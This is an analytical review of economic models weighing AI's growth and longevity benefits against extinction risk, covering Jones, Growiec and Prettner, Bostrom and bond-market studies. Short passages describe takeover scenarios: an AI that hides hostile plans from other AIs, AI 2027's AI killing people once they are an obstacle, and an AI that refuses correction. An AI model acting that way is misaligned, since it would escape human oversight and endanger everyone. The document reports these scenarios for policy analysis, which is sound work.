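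Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noting that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker calls such odds "moods with decimal points". The Harvard audience suggests he is partly right about where the numbers come from. But low estimates come from the same source, and a government that ignores a risk has in effect judged it to be small. Although the two men's estimates of total risk are far apart, their policies seem much closer. Robbins observes that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

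In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) makes the narrower claim that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. He argues that a self-interested AI would not destroy the people who keep its machines running, because there are too few robots to replace them. He also rules out a sudden leap in ability, since each new model has taken far more computing power than the last. A hostile AI would therefore have to hide its plans from other AIs for a long time. The remaining dangers are hackers who trick the great powers into war and people who use AI to make biological weapons, and Decker thinks neither is likely. Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

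Over three years this is close to the LEAP experts' own forecast of 1% or less by 2030. It is little guide to later decades, where those experts put most of the risk. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, is consistent with Decker's view about robots, since its AI first covers the land with factories and solar panels and kills people only in mid-2030, when they have become an obstacle. The dispute is largely about when machines will be able to do without human workers. Jones and those who predict explosive growth disagree about the same question. Anyone who expects robots to produce 30% growth by 2040 cannot also rely on a shortage of robots to keep people safe then.

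Some critics think the risk is low for a different reason, which is that they see the warnings as advertising for AI companies. Alexander replies that researchers without company ties are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, though sincere people can still be wrong about the risk.

### What financial markets can show

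Cowen has been asking people who fear AI for predictions that someone could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that they already make them, and that their advice is mostly to buy. Worried friends told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay off if the stock market soars. They believe AI will transform the economy and fear it may kill everyone, but the first belief matters more to an investor. Their trades therefore look much like an optimist's, which Yglesias finds a little embarrassing for them.

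Share prices can reflect how useful investors think AI will be, but they reveal very little about the risk of extinction. A bet on extinction can't pay, because nobody would be left to collect. An investor with no better use for the money would buy a share that will triple in value if AI goes well and become worthless if everyone dies, whether the risk of extinction is 5% or 50%. Collapse is a partial exception, since survivors could still own farmland or gold.

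Interest rates are a better test in principle. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expected growth and expected extinction should both raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. People who expect to die have less reason to save because they may never spend the money. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. In a simple model:

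real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth rate + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ is utility curvature, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk give an interest rate of 3%. Adding a 2% yearly risk of extinction, about 18% over a decade, raises the rate to 5%, and so would growth of 4% with no risk. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11% (own calculation). A high rate could therefore reflect either expected growth or expected extinction risk. A low rate is evidence against both, but it is much stronger evidence against explosive growth than against a one-in-five risk of extinction over a decade. Growth advocates who cite low rates against the pessimists would therefore have to give up their own forecasts of explosive growth first.

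Because real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in early 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. Investors can misjudge something that has never happened, and people who fear extinction may not borrow heavily, because they would have to repay the debt if they survived. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), published on Marginal Revolution, which Cowen helps run, also questions whether growth is a single thing. If people expect AI to produce medical treatments that nobody can buy yet, they might save more to afford them.

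Bond markets' response to new AI models makes the theory harder to apply. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond yields around 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell and stayed lower for weeks, mostly after releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress. In a simple model, this would mean investors had lowered their forecasts of growth, their odds of an extreme outcome, or both. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that the fall reflects pessimism about growth. Greater uncertainty could also explain it, since people unsure of their future income tend to save more. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields moved in one direction after releases of open models,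 which anyone can download and modify, and in the other after releases of closed models. The combined effect of all the releases may therefore be small.

Even if bond traders were perfectly informed, yields would reflect total risk mixed with expected growth, so they would not show how a given law changes the risk. If a legislature unexpectedly voted to slow AI, the vote would lower expected growth and, if it worked, the expected danger too. Both changes would push yields down, so economists could not separate them by watching yields that day.

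## Finding the highest risk that higher consumption can justify

A policymaker who estimates that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone still needs to know how much risk the gains are worth before deciding whether to go ahead. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) works this out for gains in consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, and then adds longer lives. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Jones uses two simple models to find out which assumptions the decision depends on, but doesn't try to say whether anyone should shut AI down. The most important assumption is how much a very rich person gains from becoming richer still.

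### When to switch AI off

In the simpler model, a society runs a powerful AI for T years and then switches it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and everyone dies with probability δ each year. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity is still alive with probability e^(−δT). Jones simplifies further by assuming that all the growth and risk occur on the day the society chooses T. Survivors consume the same amount forever, and without AI there is no growth.

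Let u(c) be the yearly welfare, or utility, of a person who consumes c, with death counted as zero. Expected welfare is then proportional to:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of AI costs δ × u(c), because it lowers the chance of survival by a fraction δ. It gains g × c × u′(c), because it raises consumption by a fraction g and u′(c) is the value of one extra unit. The society should keep AI running while the gain exceeds the cost and stop when they are equal. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

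v(c*) = g / δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and c* is the level of consumption at which to stop. Population size and the discount rate drop out because growth and extinction affect the same people over the same future.

Jones estimates v from the value of a statistical life, which regulators infer from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death. This value is about $10 million in the United States. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the same figure. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, it works out to $250,000 per year of life. Dividing that by average consumption of about $40,000 a year gives a v of about 6.

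Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, so AI should run until the value of a year of life rises from six years of consumption to ten. How long that takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If one person is twice as rich as another, an extra dollar is worth half as much to the richer person when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

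- *γ = 1, or log utility.* Counting today's consumption as 1, v = 6 + ln(c), so ln(c) has to rise by 4. Consumption rises 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or one in three.
- *γ = 2.* Now v = 7c − 1, and consumption has to rise by only 57% before v reaches 10. AI runs for 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should stop at once, whatever γ is. With growth of 10%, this happens once the yearly risk exceeds 10%/6, or about 1.7% (own calculation). Under log utility, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% therefore cuts the time the society should use AI from 40 years to zero. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations, and he thinks current uncertainty about the risk easily covers both.

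If annual risks of 1% and 2% are equally likely, the correct method is to average the chances of survival first and then choose T, the number of years to run AI. Under log utility, this gives about seven and a half years, at a total risk of about 11% (own calculation). Averaging the best T for each risk instead would give 20 years, which is far too long.

SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports that the one-in-three result surprised Jones, and that he warned that none of his results are predictions or recommendations. Even for someone with log utility, the gamble is only a modest improvement. If people survive, their yearly welfare rises from 6 units to 10. With a two-thirds chance of survival, their expected welfare is 6.7 units, about 12% more than the 6 they would have for certain without the gamble (own calculation).

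### Why a ceiling on utility matters

When γ is above 1, Jones's utility function is:

u(c) = ū − c^(1−γ) / (γ − 1)

The second term shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so ū is a ceiling on utility. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth 6 today, whatever γ is. This puts the ceiling at 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3, so infinite wealth could improve an average American's life by only a sixth or a twelfth. Extinction would take away all 6 units, so even a small chance of it outweighs most of what AI could add. Log utility has no ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

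A hypothetical drug illustrates the difference. It either kills a person at once or makes them permanently richer, and the table gives the highest chance of death at which taking it is worthwhile.

| Reward | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as rich | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 55 times as rich | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| Infinitely rich | Anything below 100% | 14% | 8% |

*Own calculation from Jones's utility function, for someone with average American consumption who would otherwise never get richer.*

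Jones prefers γ above 1 mainly because he finds the bottom left entry unappealing. A government that used log utility would accept a 99% chance of killing everyone if the other 1% brought infinite consumption. Most macroeconomists also use a γ of 1 or more. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider values from 0.7 to 2 and settle on 1.5 as realistic, citing studies of people's actual choices.

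Those studies help less than it might seem. People reveal their γ when they choose how much to save or how hard to work, and such choices rarely involve more than a doubling of income. The three columns of the table are fairly close together in that range and differ widely only for rewards that nobody has ever been offered. Growiec and Prettner also acknowledge that their γ measures both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to shift consumption between years. Neither attitude necessarily matches how humanity should feel about its own extinction.

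The ceiling may also be too low, because new products could raise the best life that money can buy. A king with unlimited gold a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics. Tom Houlden discusses this point, crediting it to the economist Philip Trammell, in his commentary on the paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024). If γ is 2 and AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, while ordinary progress never raised it, infinite consumption would justify a risk of about 19% in Jones's second model, instead of 7% (own calculation). The assumption about ordinary progress is generous to AI, because ordinary research also produces new medicines.

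A policymaker could reasonably start with γ between 1.5 and 2 and check whether the decision changes at 1 and 3. Values of 1 or below are hard to defend when growth is extreme, because they make any risk short of certainty acceptable for a large enough increase in consumption.

### The break-even risk of a single gamble

Governments are more likely to face a decision to go ahead or not than a choice of how many years to run AI. Jones's second model deals with this case, which Jones (2025) calls the "Oppenheimer Question" in a set of slides. If nothing goes wrong, AI raises growth permanently to 10% a year, but there is a one-off chance that it kills everyone on the day people adopt it. If they refuse, consumption still grows at 2%. The break-even risk is:

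δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI if all goes well)

After allowing for births, future welfare counts for 2% less with each year that passes, half because of deaths and half because of impatience. With γ at 2, a life at the ceiling of 7 units a year is therefore worth 7/0.02, or 350 units. Without AI, welfare is 25 units lower, at 325, because people take a long time to get rich under ordinary growth. With AI and 10% growth, it is only about 8 units lower, at about 342. The highest risk that higher consumption can justify is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%.

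| γ | Growth of 2.5% | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 3.4% | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 10.3% | 16.7% | 33.7% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

*Break-even risks from Jones's second model. The column for growth of 2.5% and the row for γ = 1.5 are own calculations with his formula and his other assumptions. Jones uses 1.01 because the formula doesn't work at exactly 1.*

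Once utility has a ceiling, infinite consumption is worth little more than 10% growth. With γ at 2, it raises welfare from 325 to 350, which justifies a risk of up to 7.1%. The drug in the earlier example justified 14% because the person taking it had no other way to get richer, whereas here ordinary growth would close half the gap to that ceiling anyway.

The column for 2.5% growth matches Cowen's forecast that AI will add half a percentage point a year, if the extra growth lasts forever. With γ at 2, that growth justifies a risk of less than one in a hundred. A policymaker therefore can't apply the break-even risk for 10% growth to the AI Cowen has in mind, which would have to be about six times safer to be an equally good bet.

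The median estimate among AI researchers in the 2023 survey was 5%, which falls in the middle of the 10% column. At that risk, Jones's gamble would be worth taking if γ is 1.5, close to break-even if γ is 2, and not worth taking if γ is 3. But the researchers were estimating the chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment at any time in the future, while everyone in Jones's gamble dies immediately. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a catastrophe fifty years away counts for much less than one tomorrow, so the break-even risk would be higher. It would also be higher if the catastrophe were a collapse followed by recovery.

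### Longer lives and lower discount rates

Better medicine changes the break-even risk far more than extra growth does. In the last column of the table, AI cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2, the break-even risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer, but an extra year of life adds a full year of utility. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as "in the same units".

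Almost all of that 29% comes from medicine. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the break-even risk would still be about 26% (own calculation). So anyone who believes γ is 2 or more and still wants to accept a large risk needs an argument about health, because GDP growth alone won't justify it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built an argument of this kind into a model of life expectancy.

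Longtermists would give the future more weight than Jones does in these calculations. He tests the effect by lowering the rate of impatience, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. If AI brings infinite consumption and no medical progress, the break-even risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3. Ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to the ceiling, so AI only gets them there sooner. The more the distant future counts, the less getting there sooner matters compared with losing everything that would have followed. The break-even risk falls to zero when the combined discount rate for impatience, births and deaths reaches zero.

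With log utility the ceiling disappears, and greater patience can raise the break-even risk instead of lowering it. At γ of 1.01 and growth of 10%, the same lower discount rate raises the break-even risk from 35% to about 56% (own calculation). Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their results support this only for low values of γ. When AI raises growth to 30%, cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the tolerable risk from 45% to 88% under log utility, but lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08% when γ is 1.5.

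Jones gets his most startling numbers by combining low discounting with better medicine. If AI brings infinite consumption and halves mortality, the break-even risk is 91%, whether γ is 2 or 3. Most of this comes from population growth. The model holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die, so the population grows half a percentage point a year faster forever. After a thousand years, the population is about 150 times what it would have been without AI (own calculation), and with so little discounting, these additional people make up most of total welfare.

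Jones recognises the problem and offers another example with a fixed number of births each year. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population once, which justifies a risk of up to 50% with no discounting. This is a better guide to what longer lives are worth to someone who adds up everyone's welfare. The 91% figure requires the population to keep growing faster for many centuries, which curing cancer does not imply.

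### Rich and poor people would choose differently

The break-even risk differs widely between people, so a single figure for the whole world can mislead. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises as people get richer, so the rich have more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from growth. In Jones's simpler model, with γ at 2, growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, someone who consumes half the American average would want AI to run for about eleven and a half years, at a total risk of 11%. Someone who consumes twice the average would refuse to switch it on (own calculation). Jones told SIEPR that poor countries might accept more risk than the United States because an extra thousand dollars matters more to someone who has little.

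The reasoning is sound, but the formula gives implausible values for most of the people it is about. With γ at 2, v falls below 1 for anyone who consumes less than about $11,000 a year, and below zero under about $5,700 (own calculation). A negative v would mean that a person is better off dead, and the large part of humanity that lives on less than $5,700 a year plainly doesn't think so. Jones notes that there are reasons why v can't be less than 1, but his formula doesn't rule it out. It therefore suggests that poorer people would accept more risk, but it can't be used to estimate how much more. This also assumes that they receive their share of the growth, as everyone does in the model.

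By the same logic, the billionaires who build AI should be the most cautious people. Jones suspects that they aren't, because entrepreneurs may take gambles that an average person would refuse. Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies.

### What Jones leaves out

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same 10% risk either way. He grants that many people think extinction is worse, and that this view would lower the break-even risk. *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, compares his break-even risk to what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter", the highest existential risk a person would accept for the benefits of AI. One commenter objects that Jones ignores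 the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues risky options. The objection is fair if it means that losing all future generations is a further loss beyond the deaths of people now alive, but Jones does count people born later, at a discount.

Jones's models also treat refusing AI as perfectly safe, an assumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise across this literature. The models leave out safety research too. Jones says it may be best to delay AI until researchers can't reduce the danger any further, and only then to apply a calculation like his.

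Houlden extends the simpler model to include delay and ordinary consumption growth of 2% a year whenever AI is off, and he spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15, because some of the growth would have happened without AI. The drop is smaller when AI brings much faster growth or γ is higher.

He then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI would bring growth of 30%. The pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk by the larger amount. The gain was as much as 3.27% of the value of the future, while the losses in other cases were around 0.4%. People with a high γ fear the risk most but gain least from a pause, because they would run AI for only a few years anyway, so a slightly lower yearly risk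 helps them little.

Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, and in 2024 he found that in many cases there should be none. In August 2025 he announced an error in that part of his code, which had searched for the best length only among nearby options. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in cases where he had originally found none. The 2024 result is therefore not reliable evidence against long pauses.

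A pause looks better in Jones's second model, where the risk occurs only once. Even when the risk is low enough to justify going ahead, waiting a little can be better. Suppose γ is 2, AI would raise growth to 10%, and the risk is 3%, which is low enough to make going ahead worthwhile. Waiting a year for safety work is better still if the work reduces the risk to less than about 2.86%, a cut of about a twentieth. With γ at 1.01, a year's wait has to reduce the risk to about 2.3% (own calculation, with growth of 2% during the wait and Jones's other assumptions).

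### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question as Jones and get far lower answers. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth to 30% a year. They find that society should then accept a risk of immediate extinction no higher than 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, a misprint.) With γ at 2, the limit is about 0.001%. They approach Jones's largest numbers only with log utility, where the limit is 45%.

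They also consider disasters that come later. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, their planner would accept AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. This follows from discounting. At 3% a year, everything after year 196 has about 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now (own calculation). In another case, an AI starts out with good aims but doesn't let people correct it when those aims go wrong. If this would kill everyone after fifty years, the planner would tolerate about a 1.2% chance of it. If the danger keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never goes ahead.

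The gap between 0.28% and Jones's results comes mainly from the value of a year of life in each model, and very little from different views about AI. At the same γ of 1.5, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 10% for growth of only 10%. He sets the value of a year of life at six years of consumption, to match what people pay to avoid small risks. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero for someone who can barely survive and let the formula determine the rest. Their results imply that people start out about 47,000 times richer than someone at that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5, and about 47,000 years when γ is 2 (own calculation). With log utility it is worth about 11 years, so their answer is closer to Jones's in that case.

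At average American consumption, 430 years comes to about $17 million for each year of life, roughly seventy times the figure Jones derives from regulators. People don't value a year of life that highly when they buy a car or choose a job. With a value of 6 and the same growth rates, discount rate and γ of 1.5, the limit in Growiec and Prettner's model would rise from 0.28% to about 16% (own calculation).

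Jones's calibration is therefore the better starting point, even though it extends evidence about very small risks to very large ones. A limit well below 1% may still be right for someone who believes humanity's survival is worth far more than the combined value of its members' lives. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary argument for treating a shared risk as worse than many separate ones. But their 0.28% limit comes from where their utility function puts zero, so someone who holds that belief would need to add it to the model directly to find the limit it implies.

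## Adding longer lives to the calculation

Jones found that longer lives can justify far more risk than higher consumption can. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses the same point to argue for speed. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if they care only about how long and how well they will live. He compares building it to a bypass operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The operation may kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the patient will die soon anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, so in his view a world without superintelligence isn't safe either.

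In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work. This restriction surprised many readers because his earlier papers helped to found longtermism. He says the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he advises readers in a note above the online edition not to fixate on the numbers.

### The choice between now and never

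The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. When the yearly risk never changes, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching the AI kills everyone at once with probability x, going ahead lengthens expected life when:

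(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If success adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. The general rule is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are yearly mortality before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If AI adds 20 years of life, making each year twice as good raises the limit from 33.3% to 66.7%. If it adds 1,400 years, the same improvement in quality raises the limit only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

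The 97% risk threshold applies only when the alternative is never to launch. If waiting would make a launch safer, the acceptable risk today is lower, just as a patient who can wait for a better surgeon should refuse many operations that would be worth having if today were the only chance.

### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. Safety work removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year, so a starting risk of p₀ falls to p₀e^(−rt) after t years, where r = −ln(1 − g). Meanwhile people go on dying at the rate m₀. Expected remaining life is:

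(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times life expectancy afterwards. The total is highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below p*, the best time is now.

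| Risk removed each year | p* | Best delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

*Delays from Bostrom, without discounting. The p\* column is an own calculation from his formula. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, his paper prints a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.*

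In the column for a starting risk of 50%, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If researchers remove only 1% of the risk each year, waiting loses more lives than it saves. If they remove 99%, almost all the risk is gone within a year and there is no benefit in waiting longer. Delays are longest at rates in between, when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes many years.

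Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Launching at once gives people an average of 700 more years. Waiting 9.4 years raises the average to about 910, even though about 21% of the people now alive will have died by then and the risk is still 19%. Waiting 40 years cuts the risk to under 1%, but 63% of the people now alive will have died, and the average drops to about 537 (own calculation). On a person-affecting view, then, some delay can be worthwhile, but waiting until a launch is almost perfectly safe can be too long.

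### Discounting, better lives and caution

These results depend on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, the 40 years people can already expect to live are worth about 18 years, and the 1,400 years they might gain are worth only 33. The highest acceptable risk, if the choice is between launching now and never launching, then falls from 97% to 44% (own calculation). Discounting changes the best delay most when safety progress is slow. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom finds that it is best to launch immediately without discounting, but to wait 29 years with discounting at 3%. With progress of 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years in both cases.

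A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If it is twice as good as life today, the limit at a 3% discount rate rises to 72% (own calculation). With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. But even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at once at that risk, because waiting a few years would give people better odds of having it. An immediate launch would be justified only at a risk of 34% or less (own calculation). When the improvement is large enough, discounting speeds up the launch instead of delaying it, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

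Bostrom also allows for caution, noting that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. He uses a curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics, to describe how quickly extra years lose value. It is not comparable to Jones's γ, which applies to consumption. In the case above, caution lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4, and people launch when the remaining risk is 20.6%.

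A curvature of 0.26 is mild. Ignoring discounting, someone whose preferences have this curvature would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life (own calculation), which is not far from the coin flip that Bostrom expects people to refuse. Researchers also estimated the figure from choices about lives of ordinary length, so applying it to 1,400 years has the same weakness as applying a γ from everyday saving decisions to infinite wealth.

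### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they have AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it widely, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that researchers can learn much more about safety from the finished system than from its predecessors. They can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with their own work.

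Bostrom divides the time after AGI becomes available into stages. In most of his scenarios, risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next twelve, at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that. The best pauses are mostly between a few months and a few years. If AGI is five years away, safety work until then removes 5% of the risk a year, and launching now would carry a 50% risk, Bostrom's planner pauses for 1.3 years once AGI arrives. If the planner could also get AGI immediately, the best plan would be to do so and pause for the same 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

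That advice follows closely from the assumed stages, which imply that sixteen months of work on a finished system removes about 48% of the risk, while the five years before that remove only 23%. Of the 44 pauses in the main table for this model, 32 end exactly when one of the stages does (own calculation and count). Bostrom gives reasons to expect the general pattern, but he doesn't derive the rates from data. If researchers have to solve the hardest problems before anyone can safely run the finished system, hurrying towards it would be a mistake.

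Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than fixing a date in advance. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows the initial risk and that researchers run a new test each time the danger falls by a further fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails such a test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures. Testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 in one scenario and shortened it from 6.3 to 4.2 in another. It improved expected welfare in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4%. Testing doesn't help if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

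A real pause could also go wrong in ways the formulas leave out. Bostrom lists many of them. For example, a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, drive AI work into military programmes, or become permanent.

### Old and young people would choose differently

Using an average of 40 remaining years obscures a conflict between people with few years left and people with many. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting, someone with eight years left should want an immediate launch, while someone with sixty years left should prefer to wait almost thirteen years (own calculation). Bostrom adds that sick, poor and unhappy people also have less to lose, and that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average even though they are younger. A policymaker who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore want an earlier launch than one who weighs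 everyone equally.

The argument would weaken if people gained little from living past about seventy, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On that view, young people could lose most of a normal life in a failed launch, while the old would gain little from a successful one. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but little evidence of whether they would accept a large risk to everyone else for the chance of several more centuries.

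### Whether AI would deliver such long lives

The 1,400-year figure is a medical assumption that the model doesn't test. According to International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), Bostrom stresses that the estimate is hypothetical, assumes an end to deaths from ageing and has no clinical evidence behind it. In his paper, he calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but it is conservative only to someone who already accepts that AI will end ageing.

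A policymaker who doubts this can put a probability on it.

| Chance that a successful launch ends ageing | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

*Own calculation with Bostrom's mortality rates, for a choice between now and never. If AI does not end ageing, people live 40 more years on average, and AI brings no other benefits.*

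Without discounting, even a small chance of a 1,400-year life largely determines the result. At a discount rate of 3%, a person who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending ageing should refuse any risk of catastrophe above about 7%.

Treatments would also take time to reach people. Like Cowen, Bostrom expects clinical trials to slow medical breakthroughs, at least those from AI that falls just short of AGI. But in his model, mortality drops on the day of the launch. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but someone would still have to manufacture the treatments and deliver them to eight billion people. If that took twenty years and mortality stayed the same in the meantime, the limit at a 3% discount rate would fall from 44% to 21% (own calculation).

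Ordinary medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, in which case far fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom examines an extreme case in which mortality falls to the same very low level before anyone launches. If AGI is already available and the risk is 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5%. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is decades away, but he doesn't estimate its probability or include it in his main results. Those results are therefore biased towards speed, and the size of the bias depends on how promising research on ageing is without AGI.

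The go/no-go formula also treats death as the worst possible outcome. If there were a separate 5% chance that AI would keep people alive for 1,400 years under a cruel ruler, in lives as bad as present lives are good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97% to 87% (own calculation). But Bostrom notes that an AI with harmful aims might not kill everyone, so the acceptable risk of building one could be higher than the acceptable risk of extinction.

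### Killing 97% of people to extend the lives of 3%

Some readers objected that the formula would also support a monstrous bargain. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Then, as in Jones's models, a 96% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 96% of people, so long as the survivors live 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept the second deal, so it is hard to see why anyone should accept the first.

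Bostrom replied online that the simple model only shows when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that people who care about equality object to a deal in which some die and others live for centuries, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. And killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even when the expected number of deaths is the same.

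The first reply is fair, but it only reduces the problem. Launching at a risk of about 20% is still justified under his more cautious model, and few people would agree to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live much longer. The other two replies explain why a shared gamble might be less objectionable than a massacre. But unlike a massacre, a lost gamble leaves no survivors to rebuild, which counts against the gamble for anyone who cares even a little about later generations.

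### The wish that humanity should continue

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that it should hurry if only existing people count. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, and fears what policymakers will do with it. He also objects that the paper ignores consent, which he would want from a solid majority of the world's population.

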